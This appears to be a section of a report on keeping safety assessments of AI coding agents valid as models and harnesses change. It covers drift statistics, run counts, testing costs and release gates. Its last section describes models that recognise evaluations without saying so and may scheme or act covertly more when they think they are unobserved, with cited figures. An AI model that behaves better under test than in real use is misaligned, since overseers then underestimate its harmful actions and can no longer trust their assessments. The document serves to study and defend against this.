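The exception in the last row matters because a new layout might cut off the end of a long command, and users would then approve something they can't see.

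Codex grew by half a million lines in one quarter, so nobody could read every change this closely. If the record lists the files behind each claim, a short script can flag the claims that a release may have affected. The script should also search for new code that starts programs or writes files, since a developer can add code that bypasses a permission check without editing the check itself. For a closed-source program, the assessor can repeat the prepared tool calls on every release.

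Each claim should also have an expiry date in case the assessor misses a change. Three months seems reasonable for default settings, given how many features changed between April and July, but this limit is a judgement.

Facchini proposes that every model response include a version record so that server-side changes are visible. The record would contain the identifier requested, the model that answered, and a fingerprint of the system that served it. Organisations would then run a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a change in the fingerprint. New York City's rules on hiring software, by contrast, let an audit count as evidence for up to a year, even if the model changes during that time.

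For models that providers can change at any time, renewing an assessment when the model changes is better than renewing it at a fixed interval, but this depends on the provider reporting changes accurately. The model name is not enough to detect a change, since Facchini's results for one model shifted while the returned name stayed the same. Facchini suggests writing notice periods and stability guarantees into contracts.

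Until providers supply such records, assessors need their own way to notice changes. They can save the prompts that a harness downloads and compare each new copy with the last. They can also give the agent a fixed set of probe questions or tasks on a regular schedule, such as weekly, using the same harness release and the same files. Where a provider returns log probabilities, assessors can track those too with little extra effort.

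### Telling a change from ordinary randomness

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of drift between two versions of a deployed system:

*D* = P(*g*<sub>old</sub>(*x*) ≠ *g*<sub>new</sub>(*x*))

Here *x* is a test case, and *g* is the type of outcome a version produces, such as answering, declining or authorising an action. In practice, *D* is the share of test cases on which the two versions produce different types of outcome. If they differ on 12 of 100 cases, *D* is 12%.

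Abbas and colleagues point out that a positive *D* isn't necessarily bad, since the new version may have stopped doing something harmful. *D* can also miss a change within one type of outcome. If an agent used to edit one file without asking and now edits ten, the outcome for both versions would be "acted without asking".

Randomness makes *D* positive even when nothing has changed. If an agent fails a case with probability *p* on each run, two runs of the same version disagree with probability

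*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

An agent that fails each case 10% of the time will therefore disagree with itself on about 18% of cases.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between identical runs, using 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs of the same set-up. Setting the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always choose its most probable token, didn't remove the variation. Processing identical requests can still produce small numerical differences that change an early token, and the rest of the run then takes a different course.

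Results on individual problems varied much more than the totals. One set-up solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its results were mixed on 37.4%. Two single runs of that unchanged agent should therefore disagree on roughly 15% to 20% of problems. A *D* of 17% between one run before an update and one after it would be no evidence that the update had any effect.

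These figures are for problem solving. The baseline is lower for rare safety failures, at about 4% when the failure rate is 2%. Assessors should therefore measure the baseline on their own test cases by running the same version at least twice. Only the amount by which *D* exceeds the baseline is evidence of a change.

Rerunning the old release on the day the new one arrives also helps an assessor identify the cause of a change in results. If the old release's results differ from its stored results, that suggests a server-side change, because the harness is the same. If the two releases produce different results that day, the new release is the more likely cause.

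*D* can also miss real changes, so assessors should report failure rates too. If the old version fails a case half the time, the expected disagreement on that case is 50% whatever the new version's failure rate, even if it is 100%. If the old version fails 10% of the time and the new one never does, the expected *D* is 10%, which is below the 18% baseline.

Comparing the exact commands would make the baseline even higher. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports ten runs of each of 19 tasks. The agents' consistency averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools used, but 0.69 for details such as search terms and date formats. Many of those differences are harmless, but a different file name in a delete command may not be.

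A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will also raise two or three false alarms a year when nothing has changed. With 50 probes and a baseline disagreement rate of 15%, about 13 probes would have to disagree before the result was unusual at the 5% level. Probes are therefore best for deciding when to run a larger test.

### How many runs, and who could pay

Suppose an agent's old version takes a harmful action in 2% of runs, and the assessor wants to detect a rise to 6%. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

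*n* = [1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))]² / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.02, *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.06 and *p̄* is their average, 0.04. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 376 runs per version. Even then, one in five rises of this size would go unnoticed.

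Testing a new release every week would take 19,552 runs a year (52 releases × 376 runs) if the assessor reused the old version's results each time. Comparing each release only with the one before could miss a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 6% if it happened in steps of half a percentage point, each too small to detect. Keeping the first version as a fixed reference avoids this.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At those prices, weekly testing would cost about $98,000 to $293,000 a year for one agent, and $1.1 million to $3.2 million for eleven. Simple tasks are far cheaper. The paper's own 7,605 trials cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. The price of a useful safety test depends on how long and realistic its tasks are.

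Bhardwaj also estimates that detecting a 10-point fall in the success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. That is about right if the old version's success rate is known to be exactly 90%. If testers have to measure both versions, the standard formula gives more than 200 runs of each version per scenario.

Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one. To choose between a 2% and a 6% failure rate, the tester keeps a score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies it by 3, because failures are three times as likely at the higher rate, and each success multiplies it by 0.94/0.98. With a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the tester reports a rise if the score reaches 16 and stops without reporting one if it falls to about 0.21. Three failures in the first 15 runs would be enough for an alarm, while 38 successes in a row from the start would end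 the test without one. Bhardwaj reports that this method reduced trials by 78%. However, 38 clean runs only favour 2% over 6% and don't show that the rate is below 2%.

Testing only after a relevant change could save more. Six full tests a year would take 2,256 runs and cost about $11,000 to $34,000 at Bhardwaj's prices. That is too much for most individual users but affordable for a large company whose employees use the agent every day. The company would also be testing its own configuration, so the results would be more relevant to it and less relevant to everyone else.

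Developers are best placed to pay for testing, since they know what has changed and can test a release before anyone installs it. They also have a reason to choose favourable tests, so an outsider should be able to rerun a sample of them. A public body such as AISI could test the most popular agents and publish the results, but it would have many to choose from. In July 2026, Barbaste and colleagues counted more than two dozen actively maintained harnesses besides the eleven they studied.

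A shared sandbox would reduce the amount of testing. Omnigent, which Databricks released as open source in June 2026, runs agents such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode behind a common interface and applies the same operating-system sandbox to each. An assessor could test that sandbox once instead of a different one for each agent, but would still need to test each agent's behavior inside it separately.

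### Release gates

An organisation that uses an agent can also require each update to pass a set of tests before adopting it. Chishti and colleagues propose this for software that relies on hosted models. In their proposal, the organisation first writes a "production contract" that states what the model must do. It groups its tests by type of risk and gives each group its own threshold. If an update misses any threshold, a release gate blocks it until someone has reviewed the problem.

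Their example is an assistant that writes server code. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, and some tests are mandatory. All of its structured output must be in the correct format, and none of its code may fail a security check. Separate thresholds matter because a better average score could hide a new security fault.

In a small trial on Claude models, database and authentication code stayed mostly stable across models, while structured output varied more. Some models returned empty output because of security concerns, and one wrapped its answer in extra data. Reporting each category separately can reveal problems like these that an average would hide. The trial did not measure how many harmful updates a gate would stop or how many useful ones it would delay, and the researchers chose the thresholds by intuition.

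A threshold of zero violations means little without the number of runs. A model that breaks a rule in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row, and the trial ran no prompt more than five times. Bhardwaj allows a third verdict, "inconclusive", when there are too few runs to decide. If a gate required a failure rate below 2%, no failures in 60 runs would be inconclusive, because the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.9%, but no failures in 150 runs would just pass.

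Gates can delay urgent security fixes. An organisation that had held back Claude Code's March update for testing would have kept the fault that silently enabled a project's outside tools. Gates also work only on changes that the organisation can postpone. It can put off a new harness release or keep a dated model identifier for a while, but a change on the provider's servers takes effect at once, and the organisation can then only restrict the agent or stop using it.

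### Limits of behavioural tests

Behavioural test results go out of date for the same reasons as code readings, and a new model can make 300 clean runs irrelevant. Their advantage is that someone can rerun the same cases after a change and measure the difference. However, tests cover only a few of the situations an agent will meet. Abbas and colleagues recommend running new cases alongside the fixed set after each update. This also helps if developers have tuned the agent to the old cases. Reading the code can show where new cases are most needed, such as for a tool that no existing test uses.

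Models that behave differently when they recognise a test are harder to deal with. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity. It found signs that the models thought they were being tested in about 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

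A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 12.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An assessor who only searched the models' reasoning for such remarks would have wrongly concluded that the newer model recognised tests less often. Donnelly's team also trained a model to mark its answers when it recognised a test, but none of the methods they tried could reliably detect that recognition from the model's internal activity.

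It is less clear how suspecting a test affects a model's behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made it act covertly more often. Donnelly and colleagues cite other research in which adding or removing such reasoning had at most small effects. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of those where it didn't. The episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* reports that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model poured a liquid after reasoning that the test probably called for it.

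Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest limiting each claim according to how it could be affected if the agent recognizes the test. If an agent deletes a user's work in a test, the claim that it can do so still stands. A claim about how often it does so is weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit could be false. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, below a limit of 10%. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in ordinary use, the real rate is 25%.

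Repeating the same test can't show whether a model behaves better when it recognises that it is being tested. An assessor would have to present the same task in two ways, once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work, and compare the results. Realistic project files and past requests from real users would help with the second version, although the model may still recognise it as a test. Tests of the harness with prepared tool calls avoid this problem because they don't involve a model. An assessor who suspects that a model behaves better under test can therefore still rely on a confirmed sandbox limit, but should treat a low rate of harmful choices inside the sandbox as a possible underestimate.
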